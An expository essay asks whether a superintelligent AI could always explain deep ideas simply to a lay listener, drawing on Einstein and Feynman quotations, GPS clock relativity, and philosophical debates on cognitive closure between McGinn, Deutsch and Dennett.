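# Could a superintelligent system always explain a deep idea simply enough for a lay listener?

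## The two sayings and what the question asks

A superintelligent system is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The question doesn't assume that one exists yet. If one existed, it would presumably understand things that no person understands, and people would want it to explain them. Whether it always could depends partly on what counts as understanding, which is a question for philosophy. It also depends on how long an explanation must be and how much a listener can take in, which are questions for mathematics and psychology. The question has become practical because AI systems now produce results in forms that few people can read, such as mathematical proofs written as computer code.

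Many people would answer yes, often citing a saying attributed to Albert Einstein, "If you can't explain it simply, you don't understand it well enough." Some add a military saying that geniuses design weapons so that idiots can use them. Together, the sayings make it sound as if a smart enough explainer could make up for anything the listener doesn't know. Their histories support that conclusion much less than their fame suggests.

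### Einstein, de Broglie and the barmaid

The saying attributed to Einstein holds that anyone who can't explain a thing simply doesn't understand it well enough. It follows that anyone who understands a thing well enough can explain it simply. By this reasoning, a superintelligent system could explain everything simply, because it would understand everything well enough. The logic is valid, but the saying it starts from is questionable, and people tend to accept it because they think Einstein said it.

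There is no good evidence that the saying is Einstein's. WIST, an online collection of quotations, found no source for it or for its variants, in which the listener is a grandmother or a six-year-old. Famous Scientists, a biography website, includes the six-year-old version in a list of things Einstein never said. When a reader objected, the list's author conceded that nobody can prove a man never said something, but replied that anyone who quotes him should provide the source. Respected organizations still repeat the attribution, including the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which lists the saying under Einstein's name in a collection of quotations.

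The nearest thing to a source is a second-hand account. Ronald Clark's biography of Einstein, in a passage reproduced by WIST, gives the French physicist Louis de Broglie's recollection of a conversation with Einstein at the Gare du Nord in Paris in 1927. De Broglie recalled Einstein saying that all physical theories, "their mathematical expressions apart", ought to allow a description so simple that even a child could understand it.

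That is a different claim from the famous one. Einstein excluded the mathematics, and he was judging theories, not the people who explain them. He also had a particular theory in mind. Clark tells the story to show why Einstein could not accept the purely statistical interpretation of wave mechanics, which holds that quantum theory gives only the probabilities of events. Most physicists kept that interpretation, and its predictions have held up, which is some reason to doubt the child test even as a test of theories.

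Clark pairs this with a remark by Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, that it should be possible to explain the laws of physics to a barmaid. The evidence that Rutherford said this is also thin. Garson O'Toole (2019), in *Quote*, a notice of research for his website Quote Investigator, cites a memoir of Einstein that Edmund Whittaker wrote for the Royal Society in 1955, eighteen years after Rutherford's death. Whittaker only reports a "popular principle attributed to Rutherford", that an alleged discovery has no merit unless someone can explain it to a barmaid. This principle again tests the discovery, not the speaker. Kaku and Holmes (2004), in *Einstein [In a Nutshell]*, credit Einstein with a blunt version that does the same: a physical theory that one cannot explain to a child is probably worthless.

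When an idea can't be explained simply, the fault lies with the theory in Rutherford's saying and with the explainer in the modern one. If Rutherford was right, a superintelligent system could explain any good discovery to a barmaid, but only because good discoveries can be explained that way, and its intelligence would hardly matter. Only the modern wording, which nobody can trace to a source, makes a simple explanation depend on how deeply the explainer understands the idea.

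The usual counter-quotation, that everything should be as simple as possible but not simpler, is not much better sourced. The physicist Matt Strassler writes in *Chapter 1, Endnote 2* that it seems to come from the composer Roger Sessions, who was recalling a remark of Einstein's, possibly in paraphrase, when he wrote in the *New York Times* in January 1950.

### What Einstein wrote, and what he told the reporters

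Einstein did publish an opinion on this, and it is more careful than the sayings on posters. In *The Evolution of Physics*, a popular book of 1938, he and Infeld wrote that most of the fundamental ideas of science are essentially simple and can as a rule be expressed in "a language comprehensible to everyone". They added that following those ideas up takes a highly refined technique, and that a reader who wants conclusions to compare with experiment needs mathematics. They acknowledged that leaving out the mathematics loses some precision and sometimes means quoting a result without showing how anyone reached it.

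Their example is the Earth's path around the Sun. A reader with no mathematics can follow a diagram of arrows showing that the force on the Earth points towards the Sun. But the arrows are not enough to predict the date of the next eclipse. That also requires the size of the force, Newton's rule for how much a force changes a motion, and a mathematical method for adding up the changes from moment to moment.

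They said the reader they had in mind knew no physics or mathematics but made up for it with "quite a great number of virtues", chiefly patience. He accepted that he couldn't understand any page without having read the earlier ones carefully, and the book has more than 300 pages. So "comprehensible to everyone" meant comprehensible to everyone willing to read the book carefully from the start.

Eight years earlier Einstein had given a shorter answer to the same question. On 11 December 1930 he arrived in New York on the liner *Belgenland*, and a crowd of reporters and photographers came aboard. One of them, from the International News Service, asked whether he could explain relativity in simple terms for ordinary Americans. According to the blog Quoting Einstein (2013), Einstein said no, because that would take three days. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Professor Einstein, Returning to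 America After Nine Years* (1930), published the next day, also gives three days as the time needed for a "popular" explanation.

The figure is not very reliable, because Einstein spoke mostly German, interpreters relayed his answers, and he joked for much of the morning. When someone asked him to define the fourth dimension in one word, he said that he was not a spiritualist. Still, the reply with the figure fits the book. He declined to give reporters something they could print that afternoon, but allowed that a popular explanation was possible if people would listen patiently.

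Einstein (1919) also wrote a newspaper-length account of relativity, *Time, Space, and Gravitation*, for readers of the London *Times*. In the translation titled *What Is the Theory of Relativity*, he compares the theory to a building of two storeys. The lower storey is the special theory, which covers all physical phenomena except gravitation. The general theory rests on it and supplies the law of gravitation. Einstein warned that readers must first learn the theory's underlying principles to grasp its nature.

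### Geniuses and idiots

The remark about weapons circulates without a named author. The most similar saying that can be traced is about an organisation, the United States Navy. In Herman Wouk's novel *The Caine Mutiny* (1951), a character calls the Navy "a master plan designed by geniuses for execution by idiots". In the longer passage that readers have copied out in Goodreads' *The Caine Mutiny Quotes*, he adds that an intelligent man who finds himself in the Navy should treat every shortcut that occurs to him as a mistake, and keep asking himself how he would do the job if he were a fool.

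The speaker is Thomas Keefer, an officer and would-be novelist with a low opinion of the Navy, who is instructing Willie Keith, a young subordinate. David Foster points out in *Book Review* (2019) that Wouk means the reader to think badly of Keefer. In Navy Lyres' *It doesn't take a genius* (2011), a former Navy bandsman recalls that his first band was still repeating the line in 1975, and adds that he met few idiots and fewer geniuses while serving.

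Foster's review also describes an example of how such a plan works. Keefer's job includes filing classified messages. He ignores the standard Navy system and keeps up a bizarre one that some earlier officer invented, while complaining about the time it takes. When Willie takes over the job, he goes back to the standard system, and the filing speeds up sharply. He needs no theory of filing to do this, because somebody ashore already did the thinking and he only has to follow the steps.

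This is a claim about use. People can use a good procedure or weapon without knowing why it works, and the less they need to know, the better the design. David Frum (2013), in *David's Bookclub*, reads the novel as a defense of the system, because modern wars are won by systems in which everyone plays a part, including the mediocre. That may be true, but it gives no reason to think that the geniuses could explain the master plan to the crew. If anything, the saying suggests the opposite, because such a design is worth having when explanation would take too long or fail.

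### The terms of the question

A lay listener here is an adult of ordinary ability with no training in the subject, who spends hours on it, not years. A deep idea is one that takes much prior knowledge or much reasoning to reach, even if it can be stated briefly. According to the law of inertia, for example, a moving body that nothing pushes or pulls keeps moving at the same speed in a straight line. Anyone can read that sentence in a few seconds, yet for centuries educated people believed that a moving thing needs a continuing push.

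A faithful explanation gives the real reason an idea is true, rather than substituting an easier one. Einstein and Infeld give such an explanation for inertia. If you push a cart along a level road and let go, it rolls a little way and stops. If you oil the wheels and smooth the road, it rolls further. These changes only reduce the friction that slows the cart. With no friction at all, nothing would stop the cart and it would roll forever, so a force must change motion rather than maintain it. A patient twelve-year-old can follow this reasoning, which is the same reasoning Galileo used. So some deep ideas do have short, faithful explanations, and nobody in this debate needs to deny that.

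Other explanations are short because they explain something else. According to one biography that Today in Science History cites, Einstein gave his secretary, Helen Dukas, an answer for people who asked about relativity: an hour on a park bench with a pretty girl passes like a minute, and a minute on a hot stove seems like an hour. It is a good joke, but it is about how long a time feels and explains nothing about relativity. In relativity, two accurate clocks that have travelled differently show different times when they meet again, regardless of how anyone felt. A listener who accepts the joke as an explanation has acquired a false belief about what the theory is, and will probably feel that he has understood it.

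The word "understand" covers at least three abilities, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. *Using* an idea means acting on it correctly. *Checking* it means telling whether it is true. *Understanding* it in the full sense means seeing why it is true and being able to apply it to a new case.

### Clocks in orbit

Satellite navigation shows all of these abilities applied to one deep idea, relativity. Each GPS satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time, and a receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. Relativity affects the clocks in two ways. The satellite moves at nearly 4 kilometres a second, which makes its clock lose about 7 microseconds (millionths of a second) a day against a clock on the ground. It also flies some 20,000 kilometres up, where the Earth's gravity is weaker, which makes the clock gain about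 45 microseconds a day. The net gain is about 38 microseconds a day. Light travels roughly 300 metres in a microsecond, so after one day without correction, the measured distance to a satellite would be wrong by more than 11 kilometres. The builders correct most of this before launch by setting the clocks to tick slightly slow.

The driver uses the result. She turns left when the map tells her to, and she may never have heard that relativity is involved. The Saturday Evening Post's *Relativity* makes the same point about its readers, who can live quite comfortably without understanding Einstein's equation. (Einstein himself undersold the theory on the *Belgenland*, where he assured the reporters that it could have no effect on the course of civilization.)

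An engineer can check relativity's prediction for a clock in orbit without knowing any theory of gravity, and even if she thinks relativity is nonsense. She needs a clock in orbit, a good clock on the ground and a radio link. In 1977 engineers did this with a test satellite called NTS-2. They left its clock uncorrected for about twenty days and found that it ran fast by about 442 parts in a trillion, or 38 microseconds a day, which was within 1 percent of the prediction.

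A physicist understands it, and the way to find out is to change the case. Does a clock on the International Space Station, only 400 kilometres up, also run fast? Anyone who has merely learned that satellite clocks run fast will answer yes. The physicist writes down the fraction by which a clock in a circular orbit gains on one at the Earth's surface,

(GM/c²) × (1/R − 3/(2r)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass, c the speed of light, R the Earth's radius and r the radius of the orbit, measured from the Earth's centre. The factor GM/c² is a length of about 4.4 millimetres. With the GPS orbit, where r is about 26,600 kilometres, the formula gives a gain of 38 microseconds a day. With the space station, where r is about 6,800 kilometres, the bracket turns negative and the clock *loses* about 25 microseconds a day. The two effects cancel where r is one and a half times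 R, some 3,200 kilometres above the ground.

A lay listener could probably understand quite a lot of that. If she is told that speed slows a clock and height speeds it up, and that low satellites move faster than high ones but are hardly higher than the ground, she can work out whether the space station's clock runs fast or slow. She cannot work out the figure of 25 microseconds, and she doesn't know why speed slows a clock. She has taken that on trust, as Einstein and Infeld said their readers would have to. By the definition above, she has a piece of understanding that rests on something she merely accepts. People who disagree about the whole question disagree partly about whether that is good enough.

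Popular accounts of this example often add that without the correction, a driver would be 11 kilometres off course after a day. This claim is simple and memorable, but it is wrong in a way that few lay listeners could detect. The figure is correct for the error in the measured distance to one satellite, but a receiver uses signals from at least four satellites and solves for its own clock error along with its position. An error shared by all the satellite clocks would therefore mostly cancel out.

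### "Always", "simply" and the time allowed

Most of the dispute depends on the word "always". Einstein and Infeld qualified their claim with "most" and "as a rule", and the cart on the smooth road shows that a deep idea can sometimes be explained simply enough for a lay listener. A single deep idea that no explainer could get across would make the answer no, but such an idea is hard to identify. The failure of human teachers to explain something is weak evidence, because a superintelligent system might find an approach they missed. Past successes also prove little, because people have only explained ideas that people were able to think of.

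Explaining an idea "simply" can mean explaining it briefly or making it easy to understand. The clock formula is short, but most adults can't read it. The sentences in *The Evolution of Physics* are easy by comparison, but the book takes a week of evenings to read. People who ask for a simple explanation usually want it to be both short and easy, and an explainer can often achieve one only by giving up some of the other, or by being less faithful to the idea, as with the stove.

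The time allowed may matter most. With no limit, the answer tends towards yes, but only because ten years of good teaching would make the listener a physicist and no longer a lay person. With a limit of one sentence, the answer is no for nearly everything worth knowing. Einstein explained relativity at most of the lengths in between, with a joke, a newspaper article, a book and, on the *Belgenland*, a notional three days. Experts who wanted the theory itself needed something closer to months. According to *Einstein Defiant* (2004), Hendrik Lorentz, one of the leading physicists of the age, worked through the mathematics of general relativity for several months before he understood it well enough to congratulate Einstein.

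Three days of listening fits the definition of a lay listener given above, since it counts as hours rather than years. Einstein's "no" to the reporter is therefore close to a yes for relativity, provided the listener really understands it by the end of the third day. The harder cases are ideas that would take someone like Lorentz more than a few months to understand.

There are three competing views of such cases. The first is that explaining is part of understanding, so a system that understood an idea deeply enough would always find a simple way to put it. People often cite the physicist Richard Feynman for the opinion that explaining is part of understanding. The second is that some ideas rest on so much earlier knowledge, or on so long a chain of reasoning, that no explainer, however clever, could explain them faithfully in the hours a lay listener has. The third is that the listener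 only needs a way to tell whether the system is right, and checking an answer can be far easier than understanding why it is true.

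## The view that whoever understands an idea deeply can explain it simply

People who hold this view give four arguments for it, none of which depends on the others or on whether Einstein ever said it. They argue that understanding something already means having a short account of it, that human minds can grasp any explanation, that teachers keep making hard ideas easier, and that explaining is a skill a superintelligent system should be very good at.

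### Understanding as compression

One argument for this view is that understanding many facts means finding something short that they all follow from. Without a theory of gravity, an astronomer would need separate tables for the movements of Mars, the Moon and the tides. Newton replaced the tables with the single law that any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, and the contents of the tables follow from it. On this argument, someone who understands many facts already has a short account of them and only needs to pass it on. A superintelligent system would find principles behind what people see only as lists of facts, so it should have short accounts of many things that now look hopelessly complicated.

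In a 2026 interview titled *Grant Sanderson*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed this with Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos. Sanderson imagined an AI producing a thousand-page proof of a famous conjecture that taught nobody anything. He thought people would then want the AI to find "the compressed representation", as Newton did for gravity. He wondered whether developers could train AIs to prefer small concepts, perhaps with a formal measure of compression, though he didn't think it would be easy.

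Mathematicians have long held a version of this ideal. In *Mathematical Problems*, his address on the open questions of the day, Hilbert (1900) quoted "an old French mathematician" as saying that a theory isn't complete until you can explain it to "the first man whom you meet on the street". People now usually credit the remark to Hilbert himself, as Lipton (2010) does in *David Hilbert Speaks*. Lipton wonders whether his own field, theoretical computer science, could come close to that standard with any of its great ideas.

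Hilbert had evidence that deeper understanding makes mathematical work shorter. His main example was the calculus of variations, the mathematics of finding the best curve for a purpose, such as the slope that gets a ball to the bottom fastest. The older methods needed extremely complicated calculations and weren't rigorous. Karl Weierstrass gave the subject a sure foundation, and much of the calculation turned out to be unnecessary. The subject became simpler for people who already knew calculus, but a man on the street would have been no better off.

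Hilbert asked for this clarity even more from problems than from theories, and a problem can be clear when its solution isn't. One of the problems he mentions is Fermat's, which is to show that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. A stranger can understand the problem in a minute or two. The proof mathematicians eventually found connects two large bodies of theory, which Sanderson compares to mountains that people had to build before anyone could ask the right question.

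Whether a reader can understand a compressed explanation depends on what they already know. Newton's law of gravitation is short for someone who knows what force and mass are, but even they need mathematics to derive the tides from it. A system could have a very short account of an idea that untrained listeners couldn't follow, because it relies on concepts that take years to learn.

### Feynman and the freshmen

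The best-known test of the compression argument is a lecture that Richard Feynman failed to write, described in Goodstein's (1989) *Richard P. Feynman, Teacher*. Electrons have spin one-half, which means roughly that each has a fixed amount of built-in rotation. Particles with this spin obey Fermi–Dirac statistics, so no two identical ones can be in the same state. The electrons in an atom therefore fill one shell after another instead of all settling into the lowest, and most of chemistry depends on this. Goodstein, a colleague at Caltech, asked Feynman why spin one-half particles obey Fermi–Dirac statistics. Feynman said he would prepare a freshman lecture on it, but a few days later he admitted that he couldn't get it down to that level. "That means we really don't understand it," he said.

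Wolfgang Pauli had already published a proof in 1940, so Feynman meant more by "understand" than having a proof. He had made a similar admission in his physics course in 1963, according to *Derivation of the Pauli exchange principle*. He returned to the question in 1986 in *The Reason for Antiparticles*, a lecture in honour of the physicist Paul Dirac, with a simpler argument very like one that a physicist named Broyles had published ten years earlier.

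In outline, the argument starts from an odd fact about electrons. If you turn one through a full circle, its wave function (the mathematical object that describes its state) doesn't return to what it was but changes sign. Swapping two electrons amounts to giving one of them a full turn, so a swap changes the sign too. If ψ(a, b) is the wave function with one electron in state a and the other in state b, then

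ψ(a, b) = −ψ(b, a).

Now suppose both electrons are in the same state, so b = a. Then ψ(a, a) = −ψ(a, a). Only zero equals its own negative, so the wave function is zero, which means the two electrons are never in the same state.

A patient listener can follow the last part without knowing any physics. But most of the argument depends on the claim that a swap amounts to a full turn, and physicists disagreed about whether the simple proofs had justified it. Duck and Sudarshan objected that such proofs need evidence that the wave functions before and after the exchange are identical, and they concluded that the theorem is simply stated but "by no means simply understood or simply proved". *Derivation of the Pauli exchange principle* tries to answer their objection. The outcome supports the view more than Feynman's first attempt suggested, because there was a much shorter argument that he hadn't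 yet found. It is less clear whether the short argument is also a faithful one.

Using Feynman's remark to make predictions about a superintelligent system raises a separate problem. If understanding an idea *means* being able to explain it at freshman level, then whoever understands it can explain it by definition, but nobody can assume in advance that a superintelligent system would understand everything. The system might prove a theorem and use it to build working machines, yet still be unable to explain it to freshmen.

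Feynman's freshmen weren't lay listeners. Becker, in *Simplicity, Expertise, and Bullshit*, points out that they were Caltech students, as most people will never be, and accepts the saying only for a "motivated beginner". Even the Caltech students had trouble. Feynman taught the introductory course to nearly 200 of them from 1961 to 1963, and Gerry Neugebauer, who set the homework, told Goodstein that many feared it. Their attendance dropped alarmingly during the course, but graduate students and professors filled the empty seats, so Feynman may never have noticed. Years later, former students told Goodstein that the course had been the experience of a lifetime. Still, Goodstein concluded that the people who benefited most were usually Feynman's fellow physicists.

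### The Nobel Prize remark

People who reject the view also quote Feynman. In Becker's version, Feynman said that if he could explain his work to the average person, it wouldn't have been worth the Nobel Prize. The line seems to have come from a *Times* photographer. Caltech's *Richard P. Feynman, Nobel Prizewinner*, a diary of the day in October 1965 when he won, describes Feynman telling colleagues at tea that the photographer had asked him what reporters wanted to know that morning. Feynman had answered that the hardest thing they asked was to explain in a few words what the prize was for. The photographer said that if he could do that, "it wouldn't be worth no Nobel Prize". Feynman may well have used the joke himself afterwards.

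At the press conference that morning, a reporter asked him whether there was any way to explain his work in layman's terms. "There certainly must be," he said. "But I don't know what it is." This is almost exactly the first view, because he was sure that a lay explanation existed and thought he just didn't know it.

Richard Feynman won the Nobel Prize for his work on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons. Twenty years later he published *QED* (1985), four lectures that explain the theory to a general audience. He represents the chance of each event by an arrow, and shows how to turn the arrows and add them together. Physics students spend years learning to do these sums efficiently. Feynman leaves out the efficient methods and describes what the sums are, so the reader learns the actual theory, though with a slow way of calculating. The book is probably the best example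 that supporters of the view have. But Feynman warned his audience that nobody, himself included, understands why nature behaves like this.

### Humans as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no explanation is permanently beyond human understanding. He bases part of the argument on computing. An adding machine can only add, but a computer with a fairly small set of basic operations can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A faster computer finishes sooner but can't compute anything the slower one can't. Deutsch thinks human minds have crossed a similar threshold. A creature that can invent and criticise explanations isn't limited to the problems it evolved to solve, and people have, for example, worked out what makes the stars shine.

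If that is right, a superintelligent system would differ from a person in speed and memory, and people can make up for both with time, paper and computers. The popular comparison with a chimpanzee, which will never understand quantum theory however good its teacher, would then fail, because chimpanzees don't create explanations at all. Deutsch scorns the idea that superhuman minds might understand things we never could. He considers it equivalent to believing in the supernatural, since it means accepting without a reason that part of the world is inexplicable to us.

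Sceptics can ask why humans should happen to be past the last threshold, and the universality of computers doesn't answer that by itself. Even if Deutsch is right, he allows the learner unlimited time and paper, while the lay listener has a few hours. An explanation that takes four hundred years to work through may be within human reach in his sense, but it isn't simple.

Running a program is also different from understanding it. A person with enough paper and time could carry out every step of a superintelligent system's program by hand and arrive at all of its answers. She might have no more idea what they were about than a clerk who adds up figures without knowing what they count. The philosopher John Searle used a similar example in 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. Philosophers still argue about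 whether the man and his rulebook together understand Chinese, but few think that the man does.

Deutsch reasonably replies that an explanation isn't a list of steps. Knowing about heat and temperature is enough to predict when a kettle will boil, without tracking the molecules. Similarly, a programmer who receives an operating system as millions of ones and zeros can, with patience, translate them into a language that people read and then study it one part at a time. The ones and zeros were only a bad way of writing the ideas down. This works well for operating systems because people wrote them in separate parts. An idea that no person designed might not divide into parts that can be studied separately. It could fill a hundred thousand pages, none of which made sense without most of the others, and universality doesn't rule that out.

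### From experts to schoolchildren

Calculus was a research topic in the 1680s, and schools now teach it to seventeen-year-olds. Supporters of the view expect the same to happen to most ideas that are hard today.

Sanderson told Patel about a case in which the simplification took much longer than the discovery. Mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree, those in which the highest power is x⁴, and wanted one for the fifth. In the eighteenth century Joseph-Louis Lagrange saw that the problem depended on symmetry. Rearranging the letters of (a + b)(c + d) in all 24 possible ways produces only three different expressions. Because three is less than four, mathematicians can use this to reduce a fourth-degree equation to a third-degree one. To reduce a fifth-degree equation in the same way, Lagrange needed an expression in five letters that gave only three or four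 different results. No such expression exists, and Sanderson thinks a twelve-year-old could enjoy discovering how impossible the task seems.

Évariste Galois later developed Lagrange's hint into a general theory of symmetry. The mathematicians who received his papers rejected them, and Camille Jordan set the theory out in something like its modern form only about forty years after Galois's death. We can now give a child the puzzle that the theory grew from, but the puzzle shows only why Lagrange's method fails. To see that every other method fails too, the child would need a good deal of the theory, which universities still teach mainly to mathematics students.

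In their essay "Research Debt" (2017), Chris Olah and Shan Carter offer an explanation for why so many ideas stay hard to understand. When a researcher publishes a half-digested idea in awkward notation, every reader has to do work that the author could have done once. Olah and Carter call the accumulated burden research debt, after the "technical debt" that programmers build up by writing code in a hurry. Reducing this debt, which they call distillation, is hard work that earns researchers little credit, so very few people do it. If Olah and Carter are right, the present difficulty of an idea is poor evidence of how difficult it has to be. A superintelligent system that didn't care about credit could distill whole fields.

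Some of the debt is in ideas that experts have known for decades. Sanderson likes a paper by the mathematician Timothy Chow about forcing, a technique for showing that the usual axioms of mathematics can't settle certain questions. Chow proposes that there are unsolved *expository* problems as well as unsolved research problems. In an expository problem, mathematicians have a proof but nobody has made it clear why the result is true. He offers only a partial solution to the problem of explaining forcing.

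Olah and Carter were thinking mainly of future researchers, who expect to study for years. Good distillation might save a doctoral student a year, but a lay listener won't spend even a year studying the idea. The seventeen-year-old who learns calculus has already had more than a thousand hours of mathematics lessons. History shows that teachers can shorten the route to a deep idea, often by a lot, but not that they can shorten it to an evening.

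People arguing about superintelligence online have tested this view with an imaginary person from the sixteenth century, who has seen guns but lives before Newton. One side maintains that he could learn how a nuclear bomb works from textbooks that broke down each concept, though not from a day's visit to a nuclear plant. They argue that if he could understand five centuries of progress, we may well be able to understand a superintelligent system's inventions. The other side objects that the average person of the time couldn't read and could barely add. The optimists have responded by proposing an experiment in which someone pays for the education of a person who is illiterate today, up to university level. The experiment might well succeed, but it would take about fifteen years.

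Still, one could probably teach him more in an afternoon than the objectors allow. He already knows how fire spreads through gunpowder. One could tell him that a certain heavy metal is made of specks too small to see, and that when a speck splits, it throws out splinters that can split other specks. Most of the splinters escape through the surface of a small lump, but in a big enough lump each split causes more than one further split, and the lump explodes. If he then works out that beating the lump into a thin sheet would make it safer, he has applied the idea to a new case. But he has taken the specks and splinters on trust, and he doesn't know where the energy comes from.

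### Explaining as a skill

Feynman once explained to a public audience why you must not test an idea on the data that suggested it, a point that Goodstein thinks even many scientists miss. He told them he had just seen a car in the car park with the licence plate ARW 357, and asked what the chance was of seeing that plate out of the millions in the state. The chance was tiny, but it meant nothing because he had picked the plate after seeing it. This explanation is faithful and takes half a minute. If good explaining consists largely of finding examples like that, a superintelligent system could search through far more of them than Feynman could, and try another whenever the listener looked puzzled.

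Sanderson has come to a similar view. He used to expect that AIs would prove the theorems and mathematicians would turn to explaining them, which is his own job, but he now suspects that AIs will also explain better than most humans. One of his reasons is that people with really new ideas often write very clearly, and he names Einstein, Feynman and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He suggests that people may use the same ability to find the right way to think about a problem and the right way to describe it. Galois doesn't fit this theory well, since Sanderson himself describes Galois's papers as not very coherent. Sanderson's examples may also reflect selection, because deep thinkers who write well are easier to notice.

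The physicist Adam Brown, who works at Google DeepMind, has said much the same about AI, according to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a Japanese account of a series of filmed interviews. The interviewers spent about a year and a half asking mathematicians and others how they would feel if a computer verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, but no human understood it. The computer would have checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that machines can verify. Brown accepted that people might have a proof without understanding it. But he hoped and expected that AI would overtake people at interpreting proofs as well as at producing them. Language models, he said, already patiently explain things to him that he doesn't know, even though he is an expert. If they could do this for new mathematics, they could break a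 complicated proof into pieces and explain those.

Brown's experience is evidence about patience, which human teachers run out of. It is weaker evidence about lay listeners, because he is a physicist. It also mostly concerns ideas that people had explained before, so a model can draw on those explanations, but a new proof has no earlier explanations to draw on.

All the interviews took place before November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced such a proof, produced with the company's AI, Claude. His first attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". So being able to find the proof did not, at least at first, mean being able to explain it. But this was one early attempt by a system that is not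 superintelligent, and a better explainer might do much better with the same material.

How much a better explainer could help depends on why the proof is hard to read. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who took part in the same interviews, distinguished between a proof that people can't follow because nobody has explained it properly and one too complicated for a person to get through in a lifetime. A sufficiently skilled explainer could presumably fix the first kind. But if a proof takes a lifetime to read and has no shorter version, the explainer can only choose what to leave out.

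## The view that some ideas cannot be explained to a lay listener

A proof that takes a lifetime to read is too long for a listener to follow. Some philosophers think there are also ideas that no human could understand, however long the explanation, because a human mind can't form the concepts in them. Other doubters think that a full account of what a complex system did may be too big to follow, or that some useful idea may not be divisible into parts small enough to learn.

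### Closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand the theory. Monkeys can think about some things that rats can't, and humans can think about electrons, which monkeys can't. Minds are products of biology, as bodies are, and each kind is suited to some tasks and not to others, so human minds may be unable to understand some true theories. If so, a superintelligent system might understand a theory that it could never explain to us.

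McGinn imagines a mind that forms ideas only by copying what it has perceived, which is how the philosopher David Hume thought human minds work. Such a mind could notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never think of a molecule, and it would never solve problems that a school textbook solves. Human minds are evidently freer, but they must still work on some principles, and McGinn sees no reason to expect those principles to let us solve every problem we can recognise.

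According to Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) in *The end of science?*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any finite thinking system has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". This argument doesn't depend on biology, so it would also apply to a superintelligent system, although the system's gaps could differ from ours.

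The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, considers all this a truism. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects the mind to be no different. Rats never learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept. He also has an answer to Deutsch, who thinks that human explanation has no limit. The search for better explanations may go on for ever, but an infinite collection can still leave things out. English is infinite, he points out, and doesn't include Greek. (The example is not ideal for his purpose, since most Greek sentences translate into English.)

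In his 1989 paper, McGinn applied the argument to the problem of how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it. But introspection shows us our experiences without showing how they depend on the brain, and he thinks studying the brain from outside won't reveal the connection either. If he is right, a superintelligent system that knew the answer couldn't explain it to a neuroscientist, let alone a lay listener.

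### What people add to their brains

In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett called McGinn's conclusion embarrassing, although he granted that some phenomena might in principle defy human understanding forever. He objected that McGinn had considered only what the brain can do without tools. Dennett doubted that anyone could grasp even long division that way, but children manage it with pencil and paper. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), he added that language gives each person the benefit of other people's thinking, which no other animal has, and that we easily understand many ideas that the geniuses of our grandparents' generation could not have thought of.

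Dennett also objects to the comparison with monkeys. A monkey doesn't understand electrons, but it doesn't wonder about them either. Because people do understand the question about consciousness, Dennett asks McGinn for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely can't understand the answer. McGinn offers a man born blind, who can't conceive of seeing red, and humans, who can't conceive of a bat's echolocation. Dennett replies that McGinn assumes these facts without arguing for them. Nobody has yet stated a question and shown that people could never, even in principle, grasp its answer.

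Another of Dennett's arguments is weaker. He suggests that if we can understand all the sentences of a language, we can understand the ones that best express the solution. But the sentence "Every finite group of odd order is solvable" has short words and plain grammar, and learning what it means still takes much of a university algebra course. The proof that Walter Feit and John Thompson published in 1963 fills 255 pages.

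Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and might have reported that humans, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. Human brains have changed little since then, yet physicists now use the concept routinely. The tools that made this possible, such as comparisons, can build on one another. Rutherford compared the atom to a small solar system, which only helps people who are familiar with the idea of planets orbiting the Sun. Newton had made that idea easier to understand by comparing an orbiting body to a cannonball fired from a high mountain.

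A superintelligent system could presumably explain an idea through a very long chain of comparisons. But a chain can be easy to follow at every step and still leave the listener with the wrong idea, in which case it isn't a faithful explanation. For example, physics students who learn to picture an atom as a small solar system have to unlearn this later, because electrons don't orbit the nucleus as planets orbit the Sun.

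Another critic, Pérez (2005), argues in *Mysteries and Scandals. Transcendental Naturalism and the Future of Philosophy* that even if the mind consists of specialised modules, as McGinn presupposes, it doesn't follow that any of these questions are closed to it.

### Having a theory without grasping it

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand". People can have a true theory of something and still be unable to make intuitive sense of it. Mathematicians can prove that a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, but it is doubtful that any of them can picture one. McGinn's evidence is mostly that we are baffled, for example by the thought of a brain producing an experience. That might show that we could never make intuitive sense of the true theory, but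 it doesn't show that we could never have it.

This defends science well, but it doesn't help the explainer much. Suppose a superintelligent system gave us equations that predicted, from the state of anyone's brain, exactly what that person would report feeling. We could use and check the equations but might still have no idea why they were true, and most people would call that a failed explanation.

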